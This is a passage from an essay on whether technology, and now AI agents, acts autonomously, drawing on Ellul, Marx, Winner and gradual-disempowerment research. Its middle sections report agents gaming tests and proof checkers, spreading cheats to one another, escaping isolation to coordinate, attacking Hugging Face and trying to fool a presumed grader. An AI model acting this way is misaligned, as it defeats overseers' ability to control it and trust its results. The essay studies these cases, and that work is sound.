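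Feedback can explain growth without any wish to grow, as it does in a forest fire. To show that capital is an agent, Land would need cases in which treating it as one predicts something that competition between firms doesn't. The 2008 financial crisis is an awkward case for him. Banks cut their lending together and made the slump worse, and the collapse was stopped mainly by governments and central banks, which are agents by List's test. Someone could answer that capital was working through the central banks, but if both the crash and the rescue count as capital's actions, it is hard to imagine an event that wouldn't count as one.

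### States and firms as earlier artificial actors

The political theorist David Runciman makes a more defensible claim in *The Handover* (2023). Thomas Hobbes called the state an "artificial man" in 1651, and Runciman argues that states and corporations are artificial decision-makers built out of people. They outlive their members, borrow money that later generations must repay, and go to war. People gave them enormous power long before computers existed. List goes further and treats group agents as a special case of AI that runs on social hardware instead of electronics.

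This matters for the old thesis because Ellul counted organisations as part of technique. If a ministry is a technical system with aims that none of its officials quite shares, then something like the agent reading was already true of parts of the technological system in Ellul's time. But a ministry can act only through its officials, who may refuse, whereas List points out that an AI system may need little or no human participation once it is running.

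Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, told a similar history in a 2023 essay for *The Economist*. People in the AI industry had begun comparing language models to the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories. Farrell and Shalizi replied that people had lived among such monsters for centuries, such as markets, bureaucracies and even electoral democracy. List's test separates some of these examples, since a bureaucracy can have a policy and a market can't. But they all process more information than any person could follow.

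Two years later that idea became an argument against treating AI as an agent at all. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, place large models in the same family as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses the affairs of many producers and buyers into one number, and a large model similarly condenses an enormous body of human text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. People imagine a character behind the answers because stories have always used characters to pass information on. Real agents perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it and come up with new goals, which large models don't do.

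This describes a chatbot of early 2025 fairly well. It is less convincing as a description of the AI agents of 2026, which run on the same kind of model but observe the results of their actions and adjust their plans. These agents are weaker at coming up with worthwhile new goals. Farrell and colleagues allowed that more agent-like systems might appear, but thought all existing ones were very far from human abilities of this sort.

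Their contrast between technologies and agents also has a problem that doesn't depend on the date, because they count bureaucracies as social technologies. A well-organised bureaucracy is an agent by List's test. Something can therefore be both, so showing that large models are a social technology doesn't show that they, or groups of them, can't act.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents could post, looked at first like a society of machines with its own plans. It opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. Agents founded a religion based on crustaceans, wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete and seemed to be inventing a private language.

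People were behind much of it. The site claimed to have 1.5 million agents, but researchers at the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran them all. Journalists at 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish agents acting on their own from those prompted by people, using the timing of their posts. The software that ran most agents activated them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post, so irregular posting suggested that a person was prompting the agent. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li classed as human-influenced. None of the six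 viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Timing is indirect evidence, because an agent might post unevenly if it seldom found anything to discuss, and a person could write every word and still post on a schedule. Li's best check used a security breach that took the site down for 44 hours, after which every agent needed its owner to log it in again. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had uneven rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if people were operating those accounts by hand.

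Posting at regular intervals doesn't show that an agent chose its own opinions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people wrote the configuration files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting.

Moltbook fails List's test whether people or agents wrote the posts. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post, so agents had very little extended conversation in which to agree on anything. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the agents did not converge and that no lasting leaders or shared points of reference formed. There was plenty of repetition, but some of it was spam, and four closely coordinated accounts produced 32% of all comments. The manifestos probably spread most widely among people, who shared them as screenshots.

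### How cheating spreads

Vaid's experiments give much better evidence of agents influencing one another. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test, so correct code was bound to fail. The agents were told not to work around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. In some experiments, they could also read a record of their teammates' submissions.

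Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid's two explanations are that the label may act as permission and that the code provides a method. The label mattered, because adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The method also mattered, because when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

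Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. In networks where the honest agents kept quiet, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others cheated 2% of the time.

These two rates are enough to produce the spread without any common purpose. If *q* is the share of the whole network that cheats in one round, and neighbours are a random sample, the chance that none of an agent's six neighbours cheats is (1 − *q*)^6. The expected share of ordinary agents that cheat in the next round is then:

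0.44 × [1 − (1 − *q*)^6] + 0.02 × (1 − *q*)^6

Starting from 11%, and allowing for the planted agents, this gives about 20%, 28% and 34%. Vaid's networks with random links did reach 34%. Networks in which an agent's neighbours were also linked to one another reached 26%, perhaps because a cheat there kept reaching agents that had already seen it, but the experiment was too small to be sure of the difference. The match isn't an independent test of the calculation, since the two rates come from the same networks, but it leaves little for a collective aim to explain.

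Other results also point to contagion. When Vaid tried a second programming problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents working on it followed the rules. A group committed to cheating would presumably have tried it on both problems. Fresh agents that took over with only a predecessor's notes cheated slightly more often if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat (39% of the time) than if it hadn't (32%). Some agents seem to be immune. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time.

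But a collective aim was unlikely to appear in these experiments. Each agent worked on its own copy of the problem and submitted its own answer, so the agents had nothing to achieve together.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how cheating spread among agents that did share their work. The agents were writing mathematical proofs for a computer to check. One discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true, and the checker accepted the result. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. The trick spread this way without any agent having to recruit the others, and the group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

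### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Copying can't explain everything the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

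OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to obtain a secret string by using one particular flaw in a program. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs couldn't be broken that way. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but one that called itself PHASEONE10841 noticed that it could create folders in a shared store of software packages and that other agents could read the folders' names. It used a folder name to ask for help. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 joined the attack.

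Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags and could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, but the agents spent days trying to fool one, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked.

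An observer could hardly make sense of this without attributing to the agents a belief and a goal that they pursued together. The agents were also somewhat organised. PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to PHASEONE[big], an agent with the same task and a larger budget, which sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Agents used the words HOLD and VETO to stop one another from acting. One asked the others for consent to email a researcher for access to some data, and it dropped the idea after another agent vetoed the email as social engineering.

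Some agents gave up their own chances to help the others, running experiments that were likely to ruin their attempts. They wanted to find out how the grading worked, or whether they could swap a program for an easier one. One agent, KAM1196A, reasoned that "We should obey collective", then tried to delay its experiment by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, saying that KAM1196A's attempt was already worthless and that the information would save hundreds. KAM1196A apparently then ran the experiment.

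All this goes well beyond contagion, but most of it fits a strike at least as well as a company. Strikers also follow organisers and give up wages for one another. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack in its busiest hour, allowing more than one reason for each.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
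| To find solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Because another agent had assigned the work, or as part of a division of labour | 25 |
| To help other agents or the collective | 21 |

Nearly all of them had a reason connected with their own task. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model that face the same obstacle tend to pursue the same things, just as people in a street all put up umbrellas when it starts to rain.

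The agents also influenced one another. The share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one of them showed it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. One agent admitted that the attack was outside its instructions, but reasoned that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." However, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 90% figure therefore describes a self-selected group, and more honest agents might have been harder to recruit.

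The group's rules were also unreliable. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that someone had overwritten its files despite a HOLD. The investigators warn that they had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and that these copies might have made the agents seem more coordinated than they were.

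The best candidate for a group agent is probably a small team on the board, not all 1,200 agents. This team had built an easier version of one of the programs and stored a copy that only agent B was supposed to change. The copy disappeared, and B didn't respond. Agent D hesitated to break the rule and looked at how another agent had handled a similar case. It then announced a countdown, and when nobody vetoed the plan, it uploaded a backup. When B returned, it thanked D. The team had kept its goal while the agent in charge was missing and had used a precedent to decide who could act, much as a firm would.

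The larger group lasted only a few days. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once, probably because something outside their control shut them down. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Later, a new wave of agents found the message board and began signing their messages cryptographically, as the earlier agents had started doing after a case of mistaken identity.

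## What changes when AI agents replace people inside institutions?

Most AI agents will do jobs that people used to do, such as settling insurance claims, screening job applicants and drafting regulations. They will work more or less as their owners want and will never join an attack like the one on Hugging Face. How much this change matters to the thesis that technology is autonomous depends on what people had been doing in those jobs.

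Replacing people inside institutions with AI agents changes little if those people were only parts of the technological system, because the agents do the same job. If it does change the system's direction, the people must have been steering the system or holding it back, and the critics who called them helpless were wrong. Anyone who believes that people lost control of technology long ago and that AI agents make their position much worse has to explain how both can be true.

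### Parts or brakes?

Within a few pages of *The Technological Society*, Ellul claimed both that people merely set technique in motion and that they disrupt it. He wrote that technique reduces man "to the level of a catalyst" and compared him to a slug in a slot machine, which starts the operation without taking part in it. But he also wrote that people tire, lose heart and make choices that nobody predicted, so every human intervention is "a source of error and unpredictability". He said that one telephone call in ten reached a wrong number because of human error. He summed up the writer Robert Jungk's view as "The individual is a brake on progress" and retold Jungk's story about a test pilot whose wife wept with joy every evening when he came home. Her tears made him so conscious of accidents that he had to give up flying.

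People can affect a technical system by making mistakes, such as dialing wrong numbers, so Ellul's comparison of a person to a slug in a slot machine doesn't hold. Ellul could reply that he was describing an unfinished process, since he called the elimination of people "progressive" and said it must continue. AI agents would then complete that process, and his thesis would be early rather than wrong. But he would be conceding that people still had some effect on the system in 1954, which he seldom admitted.

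How much changes also depends on the job. Elwell explains that Ellul thought modern work separates thought from action. In this view, the front office decides and everyone else carries out the decision, ideally in something like a dreamlike sleep. Replacing a clerk who really works like that changes little, but replacing a judge, a safety inspector or an officer like Stanislav Petrov could change a great deal.

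People who can't choose an institution's course can still limit it. Rowers in a galley have no say in where the ship goes, but a captain who starves them won't get far. Replacing them with an engine doesn't change the captain's choice of course, but it removes a reason to keep them alive. Ellul may have been right that no engineer or official could redirect the technological system, and still have missed how much its dependence on them restrained it.

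### Why institutions needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of AI risk on this kind of need. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because they couldn't run without them. People steer institutions openly when they vote or shop. But institutions also depend on human work, consent and judgement, so one that ruins its people will eventually fail. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as that dependence shrinks.

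People are on both sides of most economic transactions. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and labour's share of output has been around 60% for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns wages too. If AI systems did the work, the money would by default stop going to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what former workers need.

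Earlier machines also replaced workers, but only in narrow jobs such as weaving or arithmetic. A calculator needed somebody who knew what to calculate, whereas an AI agent can work that out too, so it can fill a whole post, and the person it displaces may have no better job to move up to. The change can reinforce itself even before the machines are ready. If young people expect software to do the accounts, fewer of them will train as accountants, and firms that can't find accountants will need the software. The law also gives employers a reason to switch, since they must pay payroll taxes and provide safe conditions for workers but have very few such obligations for agents.

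Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until even necessities are hard to afford.

The paper argues that beliefs, customs and works of art spread by copying, and have always needed human minds to copy them. This limits how harmful they can be, because a creed that killed all its followers would die out with them. The limit would not apply to an idea that AI systems could write, recommend and read among themselves. The best example in the paper is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People wrote about it online, their writing became training material for later models, and some models from other companies could then adopt the personality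 after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney is a weak example of culture spreading without humans, because it spread by fascinating people.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gave rulers a reason to educate their subjects and grant them rights. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less and can more easily ignore them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position. Governments also can't treat their people too badly when soldiers drawn from the population may refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. An automated army might remove that limit.

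The comparison with oil is the strongest evidence for the mechanism, because oil states exist. But Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil arrived. A democracy that automates might be more like Norway than like a Gulf monarchy, at least if its institutions don't decay for other reasons.

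### How one loss speeds another

Using one institution to make up for another's failure can create new problems. For example, the state could tax AI companies and share out the money. This would solve the problem of income, but citizens who used to fund the government would then depend on its payments. They would lose their leverage over the government, and it would gain leverage over them. Meanwhile, companies could spend their new profits on lobbying for more automation, much as tobacco companies spent money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. People attached to AI companions might join the lobbying.

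*Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a post by one of the paper's authors, describes how people often answer a worry about one institution by pointing to another. Someone who hears that workers may lose their economic power answers that the state will redistribute. Asked about the state, they answer that democratic culture will keep it accountable, and asked about culture, they suggest there may be an economic solution. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but together they fail if the economy, the state and culture all come to need people less at the same time.

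However, the links between institutions can spread corrections as well as damage. Kulveit and colleagues call these links "agnostic to human values", so a state that still answered to its citizens could use them to correct the economy, and the economy could then help keep the state accountable. Whether damage or correction prevails depends on how fast each spreads, and their argument includes no estimate of either speed.

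### Why no machine has to rebel

All of this can happen even when an agent obeys. Suppose an agent takes over a benefits office and applies every rule correctly. When a rule looked absurd in an applicant's case, the previous officials had sometimes found an exception, complained to a superior, or told a journalist. Now the rule takes full effect for the first time, although nobody has changed it. The ministry sees quicker decisions and fewer errors.

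An institution that replaces people with AI agents may lose the ability to go back. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the steps. Human deliberation looks like an expensive bottleneck next to software, so the institution cuts it. People who no longer make decisions lose the skill of making them, and then can't effectively challenge what the software decides. These steps are plausible, but an institution could deliberately interrupt them. Airlines have autopilots and still require their pilots to practise flying by hand. A benefits office could likewise keep a few officials deciding real cases, if it were willing to pay more than an agent would cost.

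*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the more basic objection that the convincing versions of the story either depend on AI systems that don't do what people want or end with a few people holding power. This resembles Christiano's objection to Critch, that a loyal AI adviser would warn its owners in time.

*Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* responds by asking whom the AI adviser is loyal to. The most capable systems come from large companies and governments, and by the time those systems are very capable, weaker ones will already have changed how these organisations work. The resulting AI would be loyal to an organisation, which isn't the same as being loyal to the people in it. On List's account, an organisation can have a view that none of its members holds. A ministry's AI could therefore serve the ministry faithfully while the minister signed decisions he or she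 no longer understood.

That explains how the people nominally in charge could lose influence without any disobedience. It doesn't show that everyone would lose influence, since somebody could presumably still rewrite the ministry's instructions. Whether power ends up with a machine, a ministry or a shareholder matters to the thesis, even if a citizen with no job and no savings might not care, because a technology that reliably serves a few owners is under human control, however bad that is for everyone else.

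### The missing feedback

Ellul had a different reason for thinking that institutions need people, though he didn't present it as good news: only people could bring the technological system the outside information it lacked. He defined feedback as correcting a mistake by changing what produced it. In his example of a failure to do this, builders had put up the same economical housing for twenty years despite its disastrous social and psychological effects, because too many decisions and too much equipment already depended on it. When a technology leaves people unable to cope, society sets up a social service to help them adjust. Ellul called this compensation, because it makes life more bearable without changing the cause.

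Ellul thought traditional societies could check results against a shared religion or view of the world, but the technological system had no such outside model. Computers could record many of the system's effects, but they couldn't connect those effects to the decisions that had caused them. A person had to do that, and Ellul called this the "bottleneck of our situation". He was in effect admitting that people had a job in the system that no machine of his time could do.

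Ellul exaggerated how rarely people correct a technology's problems at their source. Governments took lead out of petrol after doctors and campaigners had shown what it did to children. This took decades, which partly supports Ellul, but people did get the information through to governments.

Agents that take over an office could make the effects of its decisions easier to notice. Ellul distinguished closed data, which someone can code and send instantly, from open data, which concern unsettled questions and require the people affected to take part. The computers he knew could handle only closed data. An AI agent can read ten thousand letters in tenants' own words and report that many of the tenants are lonely, but the tenants have no more say than before. The housing officers it replaced may also have had relatives in those flats who told them things that nobody had asked them to collect.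 An agent usually has only the sources that someone has connected it to.

Whether the report leads to a correction depends on who receives it. A planner with the authority to stop building could act on it. Another agent, with a target of 5,000 flats at the lowest possible cost, would be more likely to recommend a befriending service. The office would then know more than ever about the damage but would still only compensate for it.

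### Agents that refuse

The opposite could also happen, because developers can train agents to weigh the interests of everyone a decision affects and to refuse orders that would do serious harm. Such agents might bring outside judgement into offices where people had stopped using their own. Human officials are not a high standard to meet, since soldiers and civil servants have carried out many atrocious orders.

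Developers can't yet rely on trained values to hold in new situations. Even if they could, replacing many people with copies of one model would change how refusal works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful order must pass through 20 officials, that any of them can stop it, and that each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

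or 64%. Now suppose that 20 copies of a model take over, and that they all refuse or all comply. If the model refuses 5% of such orders, 5% is also the chance that the order stops. The model would have to refuse 64% of them to be as good a brake as the officials, although each official is very likely to obey.

Real officials follow one another's example, so their true figure would be lower, and copies of a model don't always behave alike. Still, the comparison shows why a developer's training decisions could matter more than any one official's character. A model that refused 95% of harmful orders would be a much stronger check than the 20 officials, while a model that never refused would remove that check from every office that used it.

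Customers may prefer agents that obey. Kulveit and colleagues say a well-controlled AI system appeals to governments partly because it doesn't take bribes, build a following of its own or challenge authority out of personal conviction. A government that wants obedience will look for a supplier that offers it, and a firm under the pressure described in the two-firm example may do the same. Agents that refuse would probably be used only if the law required them or suppliers had enough market power to insist on them.

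Ellul would probably have denied that an agent's scruples were a judgement from outside technology. He held that technology first frees itself from the older morality and then produces a new, technical one. Its virtues are those that keep things running, such as precision, seriousness, cooperation and above all work. This morality is easy to enforce because things go visibly wrong when people ignore it. An honest, careful agent that reports its own errors has the virtues that keep an office running well.

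His best illustration was the German soldier at the start of the Second World War. The army trained this soldier to use his initiative and not to be servile towards his commanders, so he seemed the opposite of a robot, but he was not free to desert. An AI agent that may decline a task but has no say in the organisation's purpose seems to be in much the same position.

Many refusals fit this description. For example, a bank's agent that won't help with fraud protects the bank from prosecution. But if every scruple that an organisation tolerates counts as technical morality, then nothing a person or a machine does inside one could count as evidence against Ellul. A fairer test would be whether an agent ever refuses to do something legal and profitable that its owner wants, for the sake of people with no power over the owner, and whether the owner keeps using the agent.

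Ellul's evidence about human technicians was mixed as well. He cited a 1961 survey in which students at France's elite scientific schools almost unanimously saw no value in philosophy. Yet he also mentioned Paul Berg and other biologists, who in 1974 called for a halt to some genetic experiments in their own field. They stopped technical work out of conscience and caution, which he had said technicians don't do. He could have replied that the halt lasted less than a year and ended with safety procedures.

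### Would people let it happen?

The housing officers and tenants in these examples put up very little resistance. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this is a general fault of gradual scenarios. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he credits Kulveit and colleagues with bringing society into a debate that had been mostly about machines, but accuses them of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He objects that their feedback loops only make things worse and that the public in their scenario does nothing about it. He also thinks they expect much the same result everywhere, although Europe's protections for workers and the Chinese state's control over its companies could lead to different results.

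Jedlička expects conflict rather than a smooth decline, and perhaps soon. People act on what they believe is coming. Depositors who think a bank will fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to overtake humanity could set off strikes, bans or violence well before any AI was capable of overtaking us. Jedlička calls this kind of break a social singularity, to distinguish it from the technological singularity, the supposed threshold at which AI itself begins to advance extremely rapidly.

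Workers have resisted new machines before. English textile workers broke them in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data. Hollywood's writers struck in 2023 partly to win limits on the use of AI. The workers AI threatens today are often highly skilled, which may make them better organisers.

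It is unfair to say that Kulveit and colleagues ignore resistance, because they discuss strikes, boycotts, protest and revolution. They argue that these lose their force once nobody needs the people who take part. The writers' strike fits that argument well. It hurt the studios because the studios had no other way to get good scripts. A strike by people whose work a machine already does better would cost their employer almost nothing. (*Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* came out before Jedlička's paper, but it suggests a similar reply, since a protest movement also has to work through a state or an economy that may need its members less.)

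Resistance should therefore work best early, while institutions still depend on the people who resist. As Jedlička says, this makes expectations very important, because people would have to act before the loss happens. It also makes a quiet, gradual loss more dangerous than an obvious one. Powerful people have seldom given up their position without a fight. In Britain, Parliament won control of taxes from the Crown only after a civil war, the beheading of Charles I and the overthrow of James II. Ordinary workers who lose their influence one unfilled vacancy at a time may never have an obvious moment to fight.

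Jedlička does not promise that resistance will succeed. Governments may suppress it and come out stronger, perhaps for decades. Events could also follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt. The critique gives good reasons to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but weaker reasons to think it unlikely.

### Can employment figures measure replacement?

If AI systems took over people's work on a large scale, labour's share of US income should fall well below its usual 60% or so. A fall wouldn't prove that AI had replaced anyone, though, because AI could also lower labour's share by raising profits for the owners of chip makers and cloud companies.

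A shortage of office jobs would be more relevant evidence of replacement, especially if it came from posts that employers never filled, since firms could replace people by not hiring for work they expected software to take over. But hiring also slows when interest rates rise or when companies have hired too many people in a boom. And anyone who measures the shortage against an earlier trend has to assume that office employment would have kept growing at its old rate.

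Jedlička notes that when companies lay people off, whom or what the public holds responsible matters more than whether AI was really to blame. The political reaction may therefore not match the real cause. Workers could turn against AI over jobs it never took, or fail to notice the jobs it did take.

Healthy employment figures wouldn't refute the argument for gradual disempowerment. In the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while as AI spreads, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Because this makes the theory hard to test early, they also want researchers to measure AI's influence more directly, for example by tracking how many major company decisions AI systems mostly make and how much money those systems spend without supervision.

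*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that delegating decisions doesn't by itself disempower people. They may still be able to take the decisions back if they keep the right to decide, have a replacement for the agents and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. An organisation could test this fairly easily by switching its agents off for a week and having the remaining staff do the work. A tax office that couldn't get through the week would no longer be able to take its decisions back, even if nobody had ever objected to the ones its agents made.

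## Do people still stand behind the machine?

Some critics think there are always people behind the technology, which would make the autonomous-technology thesis false on both readings. A tax office that can't function for a week without its AI agents, for example, still has a minister who approved the contract and a company that sends the bills. These critics attribute the system's supposed course to the policy of the people who profit from it, and a machine's supposed aim to something a company chose to build or failed to safeguard.

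### The owner of the monster

Marx supplied the classic argument for this view, although Winner also credits him with the first coherent theory of technology out of control. Marx thought people put their lives into what they make, and grow by doing so if they own the tools and the results. Factory workers own neither, so the more they put into their products, the more powerful the world of objects around them becomes and the less they have left for themselves. *The German Ideology*, which he wrote with Friedrich Engels, describes people's products turning into a power above them, "growing out of our control, thwarting our expectations".

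But Marx thought the machine's power belonged to its owner. In his manuscripts of 1844, he argued that the product of labour is alien to the worker because it belongs to somebody else. In *Capital*, right after the passages about the mechanical monster, he introduced a "master" who thinks of the machines and his sole ownership of them as "inseparably united". Winner concludes that, for Marx, a small class had taken over society's mastery of technology. Workers were right to feel powerless but wrong to think that the machine had the power, and this illusion would disappear once they ran production together.

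This argument identifies who owns the machinery and who gains from it, but it doesn't show that the owners are in control, because people can own things they can't govern. The Russian revolution of 1917 provided a rough test by removing the private owners. The next year Lenin called for Soviet industry to study the Taylor system, an American method of timing and standardising each of a worker's movements. Workers still faced much the same demands in the factory. A Marxist could reply that officials had become the new masters, but then it is striking that two such different masters wanted factories run in the same way.

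Melman's remark that men are captives only of other men applies Marx's point to the arms industry. He worried that talk of a Frankenstein weapons system discourages people from acting. That is a good reason to look for the people in charge, though a discouraging theory can still be true. The search can also fail. According to Winner, a presidential panel that studied the US Defense Department in the late 1960s often couldn't find out where officials had made important decisions or who deserved the blame. That doesn't prove that nobody was responsible, since officials who want to avoid blame have a good reason to hide their role.

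### Small cogs

Albert Speer's excuse shows what can go wrong when people accept talk of runaway technology too readily. He told the Nuremberg court that the danger grew as the world became more technological, and later wrote that Hitler had been the first to use technology "to multiply crime". By Speer's own account, then, technology amplified Hitler's aims rather than setting its own course. Speer himself had run the arms economy with forced labour, and the court sentenced him to twenty years in prison.

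Winner discusses two later defendants, both convicted, who blamed an organisation instead of its machines. Adolf Eichmann, who arranged the trains that carried Jews to the death camps, argued in Jerusalem in 1961 that he had been a small cog in a vast system. Lieutenant William Calley was tried for the massacre of civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, and his defence called him a mere cipher in the army's mechanism. He was supposedly too close to the killing to be at fault, while his superiors said they had been too far away to know. Winner points out that if both excuses are accepted, nobody can be held responsible for the deaths.

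People can also arrange such excuses in advance. Winner's example is "plausible deniability", in which officials keep awkward information from reaching them so that they can later say truthfully that they didn't know. AI agents would make this easier. After an agent does damage, the developer and the customer may both have truthful excuses. The developer can say that it never told the agent to do this, and the customer can say that nobody outside the developer understands the model.

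The excuses may also change how people behave. Winner cites a retired general who noticed in war games that officers whose weapons killed from a distance were much more willing to call for enormous firepower. This is one man's impression of a game, but it suggests that people who don't feel responsible for a system may do less to restrain it.

### Is the master redundant?

Winner finds the main reply to Marx in Ellul and in Herbert Marcuse, a German-American philosopher who adopted much of Marx's analysis. They accept that an elite exists and lives well, but in Winner's summary its rule is "ornamental rather than decisive", and its privileges show only that it has "a comfortable seat for the ride". On this view, anyone in charge would have to follow the same course, so the master is redundant.

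People who reject this reply can point to particular people and their decisions. James Watt improved the steam engine, the Du Ponts built a chemical industry, and governments chose which inventions to subsidise. Winner thinks this sounds like common sense, but he noticed that historians of industry often also describe technology as if it advanced by itself. The economist Clark Kerr described modern technique as something that "kept spreading and kept advancing" once people had let it loose. Nineteenth-century China fits both descriptions. Its opposition to modern technology shows that societies can refuse it, but Winner adds that such opposition lasted only until a colonial power or a domestic upheaval removed the opponents.

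Scholars usually reconcile the two languages by saying that people choose within limits. But Winner called this an odd freedom, because it lets people choose only "the next step in the logic of technical expansion".

Zimmerman (2026), a technology investor who also co-founded an AI company, defends human choice but runs into this difficulty. He grants that each invention depends on earlier ones and changes what people can choose afterwards. But he agrees with Aristotle that a craft's only purpose is the one its makers bring to it, and he concludes that people determine what technology becomes. His main evidence is that they can always build something else. If they become cogs, they can build other cogs to replace themselves. Nearly all his remedies are further inventions, so he makes a good case that people choose which technology comes next and a weaker one that they could choose less of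 it. He does praise restraint, in a legend about a Japanese swordsmith whose blade would cut only leaves, but this is still an example of making a technology rather than going without one.

Ellul's own preface for American readers also weakens his position. He told them to remember that things would go as he described only "if man does not pull himself together and assert himself". Someone who could change course by making an effort isn't redundant. Ellul may have meant that the people in charge won't change course, which is a prediction about their behaviour. If so, an example of someone in charge who did would count against him.

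People could also end up somewhere between Marx's master and Ellul's passenger. The philosopher G. W. F. Hegel argued that a master comes to depend on the slave who does all the work, while the slave gains a kind of independence by doing it. Such a master still gives orders and may still get what he wants, but he depends on the slave too much to order an end to the arrangement. Many companies and ministries could end up in this position with their AI agents, and calling them either in control or redundant would be misleading.

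### Who gets called an agent?

Marx thought that workers mistook the owner's power for the machine's. Timaite and Castelle make a similar complaint about the word "agent" in *Agents without Agency* (2025). They object that AI researchers treat agency as a property a model can have more or less of. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that people attribute agency to one another, and sometimes to things, in particular social situations. Some languages mark this in their grammar. In an ergative language, the word "boy" takes a different marker in "the boy threw a rock" than in "the boy fell", and in Samoan such markers can be clues to whom the speakers consider responsible for an event.

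Timaite and Castelle divide agency into flexibility and accountability. A flexible agent controls its behaviour, designs it to achieve something and anticipates how others will react. An accountable agent can be praised or blamed, and has rights and duties for which it can give reasons. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control and design, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any part of accountability.

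By this standard, AI models are hardly agents. Blaming a model seems pointless if it can't learn from the experience, and its explanation of what it did may have little to do with the real cause. Timaite and Castelle also ask whether anyone would give an AI agent a present and expect one in return. They fear that companies will use the word "agent" to shift blame from themselves to their products, and that giving AI agents legal personhood would allow "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability altogether. They want regulators to license agency by deciding what a system may do and who answers for it. California has already done something like this by granting and revoking permission for self-driving cars.

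Their account helps decide who should answer for a system, but it can't settle whether the agent reading is true. Even if everyone had called the programs that attacked Hugging Face "scripts", the company's security staff would still have had to work out what the programs were looking for and where they would try next. The name might affect the consequences for OpenAI, but it wouldn't change how the programs behaved.

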